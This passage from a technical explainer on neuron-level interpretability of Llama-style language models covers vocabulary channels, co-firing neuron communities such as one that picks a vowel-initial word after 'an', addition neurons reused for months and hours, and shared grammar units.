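It starts by multiplying a weight vector $w$ by the matrix that turns the final stream into logits, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a neuron has one clear meaning, a few related tokens should score far from the rest, whereas if it has many, the scores should look more like a bell curve. Avrahamy and colleagues measure this with *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the scores after shifting and scaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A hundred scores split evenly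 between +1 and −1 have a kurtosis of 1, a bell curve has 3, and ninety-nine zeros with a single 10 have about 98.

ROTATE then searches for a vector $v$ of the same length as $w$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

where $z$ holds the token scores of $v$, and $\lambda$ sets how much kurtosis counts. The first term rewards a $v$ that singles out a few tokens, and the cosine term keeps $v$ close to the original neuron. Without the cosine term, the search could settle on any direction with high kurtosis, whether or not the neuron uses it. Avrahamy and colleagues call each solution a *vocabulary channel*. After finding one, the method hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector.

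A test of whether channels predict what a neuron does used 100 random neurons from each of several layers. A language model described each channel, then wrote 40 examples that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more on the fitting examples. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 71% of channels passed, compared with 49% for the better of two SAE baselines and 25% for a random baseline. In layer 22, the figures were 58%, 46% and 20%.

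Many channels therefore fail, and the SAE baselines are somewhat improvised, since those SAEs learned to describe the residual stream and not the weights of single neurons. Ablation is the more telling test. The team removed one channel from a neuron's weights by replacing $w$ with $w - (w \cdot v)v$ (with $v$ scaled to length 1), the same operation that deletes a direction from the stream. They report that this suppressed the neuron on that channel's inputs and preserved its activity on others. One neuron can thus have several functions that researchers can switch off separately.

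Combining the descriptions of a neuron's channels also produced better descriptions of the whole neuron. In head-to-head comparisons, the combined descriptions won two to three times as often as descriptions based on a neuron's strongest activations, including those made by the method of Choi and colleagues, which also produced the labels in the capitals circuit. If L23/N8079 has a second channel that its label leaves out, scaling the neuron down weakens that channel too, and fifty questions about state capitals would be unlikely to reveal it.

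## Six neurons that choose a word after "an"

Arora and colleagues started from tasks that people had chosen and looked for the neurons behind them. Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire instead searched ten million prompts for groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly uses together, then asked what each group does. One group of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Removing any one of the six has almost no effect, which makes it harder to call any one of them necessary.

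### From ten million prompts to communities

The first step scores every neuron at the last token of each prompt. If $\hat{y}$ is the model's most likely next token and $h_j$ is the neuron's activation, the score is

$$a_j = \left| h_j \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y} \mid x)}{\partial h_j} \right|$$

A neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.3 scores 0.6, a rough estimate of how far the log-probability would move if the activation went to zero. The score is an absolute value, so a neuron that lowers the log-probability can score as high as one that raises it. Unlike RelP, the method uses the slope from the original network. The team kept the top five neurons in each of layers 0 to 29, or 150 per prompt, and skipped the last two layers because attributions there were less concentrated in a few neurons.

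Half of the prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web text. The team added about half a million more prompts from sources such as program code and quiz questions, chosen for behaviours already known to depend on few neurons.

In a smaller run of one million prompts, the team compared this score with several alternatives. Communities built from this score explained 9.94% of test prompts, in a sense defined below. The slope alone gave 6.31%, and the activation alone gave less than 3%, slightly worse than groups with shuffled members. This supports Arora and colleagues' criticism of an earlier comparison that chose its baseline neurons by how active they were.

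The second step builds a graph in which every neuron is a node. For each pair, the team counted the prompts for which both neurons were on the list, then converted that count into a z-score, which measures how far it exceeds chance. If two neurons are each on the list for 1% of ten million prompts, they should coincide on about 1,000 by chance. If they coincide on 2,000, the usual formula gives a z-score of about 32. The team kept only pairs with a z-score of at least 8 and at least five shared prompts.

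The third step divides the graph into communities with the Leiden algorithm, which searches for groups whose members are strongly linked. It scores a group by adding the z-scores between its members and subtracting a constant $\gamma$ for every pair. In an invented example, three neurons have pairwise z-scores of 300, 300 and 100. At $\gamma = 128$, the group scores 700 − 384 = 316 and stays together. At $\gamma = 256$, it scores 700 − 768 = −68, so keeping one strongly linked pair and dropping the third neuron gives a better score. A higher $\gamma$ therefore gives smaller groups. The team ran the algorithm at six values of $\gamma$ from 32 to 1,024, pooled the results, removed 17 always-on neurons and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

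These groups are only candidates, because neurons that are important on the same prompts may have unrelated functions. The last step is to test each group on new prompts, within a set of layers $S$, by setting neurons to zero at the final token and measuring the KL divergence from the original prediction.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in $S$ | KL divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
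| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

If the model was certain of a token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability fell to about one half, and 0.2 that it fell to about 0.82. A community *explains* a prompt if it passes all three tests in the same unbroken run in its list of layers. The team tried every such run, so a community spread over six layers has 21 chances to pass.

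Mueller (2024) writes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally don't consider setting activations to zero principled unless zero is the unit's default value, and lists using the average activation as one alternative. Comparisons with other neurons and the kind of error an ablation produces therefore matter more than the size of the divergence alone.

### The "an" community

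After "Diagnostic services play an", Llama gives "essential" a probability of 0.75. With the community removed, its top prediction is "crucial", at 0.33. "Crucial" fits the meaning about as well as "essential" but is ungrammatical after "an". General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce such a specific error.

An older study, *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, describes a single MLP neuron in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, that is crucial for predicting the token "an". GPT-2 Large has to choose the article before it writes the noun, whereas the community of neurons in Llama acts after "an" is in the text.

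The community passed the tests on 20,339 held-out prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". That percentage doesn't show how often the community matters when a prompt ends in "an", so the team sampled 8,000 such prompts, whether or not the community had passed the tests on them. They tested six neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. The model's top token had an average probability of 0.57 before any intervention.

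| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons thus preserve most of what these feed-forward blocks contribute to the prediction. The attention blocks and the other 26 feed-forward blocks keep running, so the six neurons don't choose the word by themselves. Other parts of the model presumably determine that "essential" suits the sentence.

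Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers. This may be because the remaining neurons still promote words that fit the meaning, and nothing suppresses the ones that start with a consonant, such as "crucial".

Predictions for some prompts were largely unaffected. After "to give you an", the model still predicted "example", probably because the phrase is common enough for other parts of the model to complete it.

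Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. This is a weak control because most neurons have little influence on any given prediction. A stronger control would have been to remove six neurons with high attribution scores but no connection to "an".

The evidence that this group is specific is better than the evidence for the state-capital neuron L23/N8079, which Arora and colleagues tested only on questions about capitals. Shilov and colleagues tested the group on held-out prompts on any subject, as long as at least one member was among the top five neurons in its layer. But the 99.7% figure counts only prompts on which the group was both necessary and sufficient. If removing the group also damaged a prediction that depended on many other neurons in the same layers, that prompt would fail the sufficiency test and not be counted. Measuring the effect of removal alone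 on ordinary text would show whether this happens.

### Removing every combination of the six

To see how the six neurons in the community work together, the team took 100 prompts on which the community passed and removed every other neuron in the six layers except the always-on ones. They then tested all $2^6 = 64$ combinations of keeping or removing each of the six. L14:11888 means neuron 11,888 in layer 14.

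| Members kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.07 |
| L5:3846 and L12:14182 | About 0.2 |
| All except L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| L14:11888 alone | 0.68 |
| All except L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

L14:11888 has the strongest effect of any single member and recovers most of the community's effect by itself. Removing it from the full group changes almost nothing, because the other five make up for it. Two of those five, L5:3846 and L12:14182, together nearly match the full community's effect. Most of their effect remains when L14:11888 is off, so they don't work mainly by activating it, even though both are in earlier layers.

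This is the redundant voting mentioned earlier. The "votes" are unequal, and several combinations are enough to produce the right kind of word.

The community that copies names from earlier in the text behaves differently. In one example, a passage about malware mentions the file "Delta.exe" and later reaches the words "should check the". The intact model predicts "Delta" with near certainty, but without the community's seven neurons it predicts "location". When the team repeated the subset experiment on this community, removing L23:6134 alone raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

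*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful vocabulary for this contrast by describing the connections in a circuit as logic gates. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, so removing one changes little. In an AND gate, every input is required, so removing one stops the effect. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately, so removing one weakens the effect. The paper's experiments suggest that OR gates usually join backup routes for the same function, and that AND gates often join different functions.

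The "an" community is closer to an OR gate, though an imperfect one, since L14:11888 alone leaves a divergence of 0.68. The copying result could come from an AND gate or from a single neuron that is responsible for nearly all of it while the other six contribute little. Removing that neuron has the same effect in both cases, so distinguishing them requires testing the neuron by itself.

Chen and colleagues point out that removing parts from a working model can find complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and that restoring parts to a disrupted model has the opposite weakness. Testing every combination avoids both problems, but the number of combinations doubles with each added neuron. Six neurons need 64 tests, and a community of 128 would need about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

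### When one neuron is "necessary"

Ablation studies usually rely on a counterfactual idea of cause, in which an outcome depends on an event if it would not have happened without that event. Mueller traces this idea to David Hume, and David Lewis formalised it in 1973. The test fails when an outcome is *overdetermined*, meaning that it has several causes, each of which would have been enough. If two people throw stones through the same window at the same moment, the window would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but it would be strange to conclude that neither stone did anything. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point about neural networks, where redundancy is common: if a behaviour survives an ablation, the ablated part may still have been helping to produce it.

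L14:11888, for example, looks unimportant when the neurons are removed one at a time, but ranks first among the six when they are kept one at a time. Both results are correct, so a claim that a neuron is "necessary" should specify which other neurons were still working.

This also applies to the copying neuron, L23:6134, which the team removed after removing nearly every neuron outside the community in the same four layers. The 7.37 result shows that the rest of the community can't replace it. It doesn't measure the damage from switching off that neuron alone in the intact model, because some of the neurons outside the community might compensate. The same caution applies to the single removals from the "an" community, though there the remaining neurons were enough without help from outside the community.

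A whole community can also have backups elsewhere. For most "an" prompts, no backup made up for the loss of all six neurons, as the median divergence of 4.99 shows. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for backups more directly by removing a circuit for the concept of animacy and repeating the search on what remains. In four models, the second search found no compact circuit that worked, though the paper notes that a backup spread over many more connections could still exist.

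Redundancy also means that individual neurons may not be the right unit for describing this behaviour. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some communities may be circuits whose neurons carry out successive steps, while others may reinforce one or two shared directions across layers. If the six "an" neurons all write along a direction that means roughly "the next word starts with a vowel", their total contribution along it would matter more than which neurons supplied it, as in the earlier five-neuron example.

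The subset results fit this idea but don't establish it, since neurons can also substitute for one another by writing in different directions that have similar effects on later layers. Comparing the six output vectors $w_j$ would be a simple first check. A stronger test would remove all six neurons, add the proposed direction to the residual stream, and check whether the model again predicts words that start with a vowel. If it did, the six neurons would be a feature-specific group that writes a steering direction. Shilov and colleagues report neither experiment.

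### How much of the model's behaviour the communities cover

The method found thousands of other communities. A community of nine neurons chooses between "is" and "are" after "there". Another nine neurons, all in the first seven layers, detect the plural ending "-s", and without them the model treats the previous word as singular. Two neurons in layer 29 suppress the word "fraction", and in one example, removing them raised the probability of "fractions" from 0.21 to 0.74. A community for "each other" promotes "each" only where the phrase fits.

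Shilov and colleagues asked a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, to sort 5,281 communities by function. The last column gives each class's share of the prompts that these communities explain.

| Function | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a token | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
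| Completing a split word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Most of these functions are fairly shallow. The few grammar communities apply to many prompts, while the more numerous topic communities, such as one for football vocabulary, apply to fewer. The labels are the weakest part of this evidence, and Shilov and colleagues warn that some may be wrong or too broad.

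Together, the communities explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of held-out prompts, which is a loose standard because the model has 32 layers. A single community explained at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts and at least twelve on 3.3%. Communities of at most 16 neurons explained at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

The random baseline reached about 3%. To build it, the team shuffled neurons between communities while keeping each neuron in its own layer, which preserved the size of every community and how often each neuron appeared. This baseline is demanding because the shuffled groups still contain neurons that are known to matter somewhere. Some of these groups may pass because one powerful neuron accounts for a layer by itself. The gap between 3% and 10.3% is therefore evidence that the grouping captures something real, but the 10.3% can't all be credited to neurons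 working together.

The share of Llama's behaviour that depends on small groups of neurons could be higher than 10.3%, because the search can miss a group if the prompts contain too few examples of its behaviour, or if the attribution score or the clustering fails. Shilov and colleagues speculate that training may favour small dedicated groups for frequent tasks that need exact answers, such as closing a parenthesis. They haven't tested this, and frequent tasks are also easier to find with their method.

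Researchers still dispute the broader case for studying plain neurons. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 70% of a sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does.

### Why the search tends to miss hubs

Most of the communities have narrow functions, but this is weak evidence about how common hub neurons are, because two steps in the search make it less likely to find them.

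The z-score discounts neurons that are important on many prompts. This is reasonable, because such neurons coincide with almost everything, but it also lowers the scores of real partnerships. For example, if a specialised neuron makes the list on 0.1% of ten million prompts, and a partner makes it on exactly the same prompts, the usual formula gives their link a z-score of about 3,160. If a hub makes the list on 20% of all prompts, including every one of those, its link to the specialised neuron has a z-score of only about 200, even though the specialised neuron never appears without it. At $\gamma = 256$, the algorithm would leave the hub out of the pair's community, even if the pair couldn't work without it.

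The clustering adds a second obstacle because it puts each neuron in only one community at each value of $\gamma$. A neuron that helps with addition, dates and list numbering can be grouped with the neurons for only one of those tasks. Pooling six values of $\gamma$ allows some overlap, but a neuron can still belong to at most six of the pooled communities, and these will often be larger and smaller versions of the same group. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may not match how the model is organised and suggest a method that permits overlapping groups.

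The team removed the always-on neurons, so no community contains them either. The six "an" neurons preserved the prediction together with four always-on neurons, and the published results don't show how well the six would do without those four.

Because the method examines only the final token, it also misses structure at earlier tokens. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the two numbers where they appear, while others add them at the equals sign. The method can find only the second group. The same limitation applies to copying, where attention heads probably bring the name forward from earlier in the text. Shilov and colleagues think the copying community may work alongside such heads, but they have not tested this.

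## Addition neurons reused for months, weekdays and hours

To answer "What month is five months after October?", Llama 3.1 8B seems to add 5 to 10, get 15, and then convert 15 to March. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced much of this addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. The same neurons help with questions about weekdays and hours, and with plain sums such as "6+8=".

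Llama makes more mistakes when the count passes December. With offsets of up to two years, it answered every question correctly when the month's number plus the offset was at most 12, but only 55% when the sum was higher. For hours, accuracy fell from 100% to 61%. These drops are evidence against another plausible method. Language models represent months and weekdays in circular arrangements, so a model could move five places around the circle from October to March without computing 15. Passing December should make no difference to a model that uses this method.

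### From a subspace to 28 neurons

Arora et al. and Shilov et al. scored neurons directly, whereas Feucht et al. started with directions in the residual stream and used them to find the neurons.

They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Researchers first propose a variable that the model might compute, such as the starting month, and DAS then searches for the part of the activations that holds it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

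Take the prompts "two months after April" and "six months after October". If researchers could copy only the starting month from the second prompt into the first, the model should answer "December", which is two months after October. DAS makes the copy at the last token with

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

where $h_o$ is the residual stream for the original prompt and $h_c$ is the stream for the other one. The columns of $R$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, which together span a subspace. With a single direction $v$, if $h_o \cdot v = 2$ and $h_c \cdot v = 5$, the formula adds $3v$. Each copy is therefore a form of steering in which the second prompt sets the strength. Gradient descent adjusts $R$, and leaves the model's weights alone, until the copies produce the expected answers.

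The team trained DAS separately for each task on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested it on 512 others. Just before layer 18's feed-forward block, copying the starting month gave the expected answer 93% of the time, and copying the offset did so 98% of the time. After the block, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and copying the answer began to work, succeeding on 85% of test pairs for months and 94% to 98% for the other tasks. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs in this block.

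A successful copy doesn't prove that the subspace holds the proposed variable in the form researchers imagined. In the original DAS experiments, a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word entails another turned out to break down into representations of the words themselves.

To find the neurons, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output vector $w_j$ lies in the subspace for the answer:

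$$\omega_j = \frac{\lVert R^\top w_j \rVert}{\lVert w_j \rVert}$$

A neuron scores 1 if it writes entirely inside the subspace and 0 if entirely outside. The subspace for sums has 16 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector would score about 0.06. The team set the threshold at 0.4 by eye, which gave 28 neurons for sums, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the hour, month and weekday neurons were among the 28 for sums, except one hour neuron.

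The score uses only the weights, so it can include a neuron that writes in the right direction but rarely fires. It can also miss a neuron that affects the answer by writing in a different direction.

### Five months after October

The best evidence that the model computes a sum comes from copying between tasks. Copying the answer subspace from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition prompt tended to make the model output 14. Across month questions, the model gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never output a month. Sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers even though both correspond to March, so the model had not yet converted them to months.

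Copying also worked from addition prompts into month questions, with accuracy about as high as on ordinary month questions. For example, copying from "6+8=" made the model answer "February". When Llama got a month question wrong, copying from it into an addition prompt revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, which helps explain the mistakes. For "twenty months after October", the model can reach 30 and then fail to convert it to June.

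Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that the results for weekdays were messier. To fit the results, they had to number Monday as 5 in the copying experiments and Saturday as 0 in the steering experiments. Choosing the numbering this way makes the evidence for weekdays weaker than the evidence for months and hours.

The sum itself is spread over several circles. A *Fourier feature* with period $T$ represents a number $n$ as the point

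$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

which goes once around a circle each time $n$ increases by $T$. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) had already found a separate circle for each decimal digit of ordinary numbers in Llama 3 8B. Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in sums, and saw base-10 circles for months, weekdays and hours too. October plus five works like this:

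| Period | October (10) | Five | Sum (15) | Some other sums at the same angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 1, 3, 5 |
| 5 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 5, 10, 20 |
| 10 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 5, 25, 35 |
| 20 | 180° | 90° | 270° | 35, 55, 75 |
| 50 | 72° | 36° | 108° | 65, 115, 165 |

On each circle, the angles of the two inputs add up to the angle of their sum. Every sum that a month question produces has its own position on the circle with period 50, but consecutive sums such as 14, 15 and 16 are only about 7° apart. On the circle with period 2, 15 is directly opposite both 14 and 16. When the team switched off only the two neurons for period 2, probability shifted to neighbouring answers that were odd when they should have been even, or the reverse.

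Adding angles stored as sines and cosines requires multiplication, because $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. Llama's neurons are suited to this because each multiplies two readings of the stream. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends mostly on the starting hour and another that depends mostly on the offset. In neuron 8,887, for example, one reading responds to hours that are multiples of five, and the other to offsets such as six and eleven. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points roughly at the correct sum.

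The team also steered the model with these circles, training probes to find them on plain sums and then using the probes' directions to set a new sum in prompts about months, weekdays and hours. On average, the model's answers moved to the chosen target, even though the probes had never seen those tasks. But the team had to enlarge the circles to ten times their usual size, which Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* acknowledges leaves the story "compelling, but incomplete". Steering also largely failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". The copying experiments are more convincing because they insert values that the model produced on real prompts. Neither experiment shows how later layers turn 15 into March, which Feucht and colleagues leave for future work.

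### Removing the 28 neurons

The neurons passed tests of necessity and sufficiency within layer 18. The table gives percent accuracy for offsets of up to one full cycle of months, weekdays and hours.

| Task | Intact model | The 28 set to zero | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two numbers up to 100 | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
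| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |

Feucht and colleagues don't report the effect of removing 28 random neurons, but it would probably be very small, because removing all 14,308 other neurons in the layer lowered accuracy on sums by only 8 points (fourth column). Accuracy without the 28 selected neurons is still well above chance, so other parts of the model contribute. When only those 28 were kept, most of the errors on sums came from pairs of large numbers, perhaps because the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

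Results on reworded questions were less consistent. On one about the time of a flight, the intact model scored 39%, compared with 23% without the 28 neurons and 20% when they were the only neurons kept in the layer. They seem to be necessary for that wording but far from sufficient.

Shilov and colleagues checked the list with the gradient-based score that they later used to find communities. For each task, they ranked layer 18's neurons by average score on 256 prompts. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 reference neurons for addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Forty neurons picked at random from the layer would include fewer than 0.1 reference neurons on average.

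This is good evidence that the 28 neurons aren't an artefact of DAS, because the score doesn't use the learned subspaces. It is less independent than a replication by another team, since three of the five researchers also worked on *Arithmetic in the Wild* and the prompts came from that study. For addition, 23 of the top 40 neurons are not among the 28, so the 28 may be only some of the layer 18 neurons involved in addition.

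Shilov and colleagues also found a community of eight addition neurons in layers 18 and 19 when they searched mostly ordinary text. In one example, a news report gives a total of 43 active cases, followed by "40 at the border and". The model correctly continues with "three", but without the eight neurons it predicts "four".

### Many rules or one method

An earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), describes arithmetic in a closely related model quite differently. It concludes that Llama 3 8B uses a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules that each make some answers more likely.

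They replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its value on a different arithmetic prompt, and measured how the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed. For each of the four basic operations, they kept the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers. They then checked whether the prompts that most activated each neuron matched patterns such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". For 91% of the neurons, at least one pattern matched 60% or more of those prompts.

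Some patterns will fit by chance when there are so many to try, so the ablations are stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts that the rule covered, and by less on other prompts.

The two accounts mostly agree about individual neurons. A neuron with period 2 follows a rule about odd and even numbers, and one with period 10 follows a rule about last digits. A neuron with period 100 can stay positive over 50 consecutive numbers, so on a limited set of sums it could look like a range detector. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism.

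The two accounts differ more over how the neurons work together. In Nikankin and colleagues' bag of heuristics, each rule separately makes certain answers slightly more likely. In Feucht and colleagues' account, neurons with the same period jointly produce a position on a circle, and a single neuron's output may not point to the right answer at all. Feucht and colleagues explain one step of addition in one layer, while Nikankin and colleagues cover four operations across the second half of the model, so a precise addition step in layer 18 could easily be part of a larger, less orderly process.

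One could compare them by looking for rules that don't fit base 10. Nikankin and colleagues' categories include remainders after division by 3, 7 and 13, which match none of the six periods. If many of the influential neurons in layer 18 followed such rules during addition, the Fourier account would be very incomplete.

Models also seem to reuse heuristic neurons across different ways of writing the same problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a small set that three Llama 3 models use for problems written as symbols, Python code or words. When a model solved one version of a problem but failed another, copying these neurons' activations from the solved version into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather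 than from separate circuits. However, the copied activations may simply contain the answer, in which case the correction would be weak evidence about why the model failed.

Other language models may add differently. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that when models learned from scratch to add numbers that each fit in one token, their representations varied with the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights.

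### Counting tasks or operations

Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy by 70 points on sums, 51 on weekdays, 44 on months and 42 on hours. If each task counts as a separate behaviour, the neurons are clearly shared, and the earlier formula for how many behaviours a unit effectively serves gives 3.8 out of a possible 4. But all four tasks are addition, so if behaviours are counted by operation, the losses belong to a single behaviour and the formula gives 1.

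Whether it is more useful to call these neurons shared or specific to addition depends on the purpose. Calling them specific to addition better explains what they compute. But removing them to stop a model from answering questions about months would also ruin its arithmetic, so for that purpose they should be treated as shared.

The number of tasks a neuron matters for also varies within the group. The two neurons with period 100 matter only for plain sums, probably because the other tasks never produce totals that large. They are specific by either count. One of the two neurons for odd and even sums passed the threshold for all four tasks, but it handles only a small part of the addition.

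The 28 neurons are a poor example of hubs as defined here, because a hub has to matter for *unrelated* behaviours and these tasks share a step. It was not obvious in advance that they would share one. If the model had answered questions about months by moving around a circle of months, those questions would have had much less in common with plain sums. A researcher who only ablated the neurons, without copying activations between tasks, could reasonably have called them hubs.

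Addition may also be too narrow a label. Nikankin and colleagues found that the important neurons for any two arithmetic operations had an average overlap of 54%, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. For sets of equal size, this means that two operations share about 70% of their important neurons, though Nikankin and colleagues treat the overlap as fairly low and analyse each operation separately. Feucht and colleagues didn't test subtraction or questions such as "What month is four months before July?", so their 28 neurons may serve other operations too.

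They also didn't remove the neurons while the model processed text unrelated to arithmetic. Until someone does, the neurons are a good candidate for a feature-specific group, but the evidence for them has the same gap as the evidence for the state-capital neuron.

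## Grammar, language and culture neurons and how far they overlap

Feucht and colleagues selected neurons for each task separately and compared the lists, which showed that questions about months and hours share neurons with plain sums. Four other studies select units for several grammatical rules, languages, cultures or word classes. One study selects coordinates of the residual stream, another selects single weights, and the other two each select a different one of the two readings that a Llama-style neuron multiplies together. The amount of sharing they find also depends on how many units they select and how much overlap would occur by chance.

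### Chance overlap between two sets

Suppose two sets each contain 1% of a model's units, picked at random. Each unit in the first set has a 1% chance of being in the second, so on average the sets share 1% of their members. Google's Gemma 3 4B, for example, has 34 layers with 2,560 residual-stream coordinates each, or 87,040 units in total. Two random sets of 870 units share on average

$$\frac{870 \times 870}{87{,}040} \approx 8.7$$

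units, give or take about 3. An overlap of 10%, or 87 units, would be far above chance. With sets of 5% the chance level is also 5%, so the same 10% would mean much less.

This calculation assumes that every unit is equally likely to be selected. If both sets come entirely from the same quarter of the layers, each contains 4% of the units there, and the chance level rises to 4%. Sets from different layers can't overlap. Some overlap may therefore reflect the units' location rather than their function.

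### Which kinds of agreement share units

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied seven models with between 1.5 and 7.2 billion parameters. They used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one. Their units are coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, read at the last token of the sentence.

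For each phenomenon, the team compared the absolute value of each unit's activation on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They ranked the units by a t-statistic, which is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error, and kept the top 1%. Using absolute values can miss useful units. A unit that is always near +2 on grammatical sentences and near −2 on ungrammatical ones separates them perfectly, but its absolute value is about 2 on both, so it scores about zero.

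To check that the selection was stable, they split each phenomenon's pairs into two halves and selected units on each half separately. The two sets shared 63% to 95% of their units across phenomena. As a control, they arbitrarily labelled half of a set of grammatical sentences "ungrammatical", and the overlap fell to 1.03%, almost exactly chance level.

They then compared the sets for different phenomena:

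| Sets compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two determiner–noun phenomena ("these books") | 68.91% |
| Two subject–verb phenomena ("the books are") | 40.29% |
| Two anaphor phenomena ("the girl saw herself") | 23.10% |
| Two phenomena from different agreement categories | 15.26% to 23.17% |
| An agreement phenomenon and one of another kind | 5.72% to 8.23% |
| Two random sets | 1% |

Different kinds of agreement thus share many more units with each other than with the rest of grammar. Location could explain part of this, because the units for subject–verb and determiner–noun agreement are mostly in the final layers. But location alone would produce an overlap of 15% to 23% only if both sets were randomly distributed within about 4% to 7% of the model's units, which is only one or two layers in Gemma. Measuring the overlap between random sets drawn from the same layers as the selected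 units would show how much location contributes.

In another control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another word of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units selected for these swaps shared 13.33% with the agreement units. They conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax. However, 13.33% is only slightly below the lowest overlap between agreement categories and well above the overlap with other grammatical phenomena, so some of the shared units may simply respond to an unexpected word.

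The team also argues that the models have no generic syntax units, and no unit was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. But that standard is strict, and one unit in Gemma was in the top 1% for 52 of them. This unit is a reasonable candidate for a hub, although it is a coordinate of the residual stream, not an MLP neuron. The team doesn't report what happens when only this unit is removed.

Overlap between languages is lower. In Gemma, English and Russian agreement phenomena shared 9.99% of their units on average, or about 87 units, compared with 9 expected by chance. English and Chinese shared 2.22%, or about 19 units. In a wider comparison of subject–verb agreement in 57 languages, languages with more similar syntax shared more units.

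### Why the gap shrinks when more units are removed

To test whether the selected units affect the model's judgements, the team chose the units using half of the sentence pairs and set them to zero. They then measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in the other half. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Units set to zero | Selected units | Random units | Ratio |
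|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 1.2 |

Removing 5% of units causes the largest drop but gives the weakest evidence of specificity, because removing random units does 84% as much damage as removing the selected ones. Most of the drop therefore reflects general harm to the model. Going from 1% to 5% added about 11 points of damage for random units but fewer than 8 for selected ones. Damage doesn't simply add up, but this suggests that units ranked between the top 1% and the top 5% matter no more to the phenomenon than random units do.

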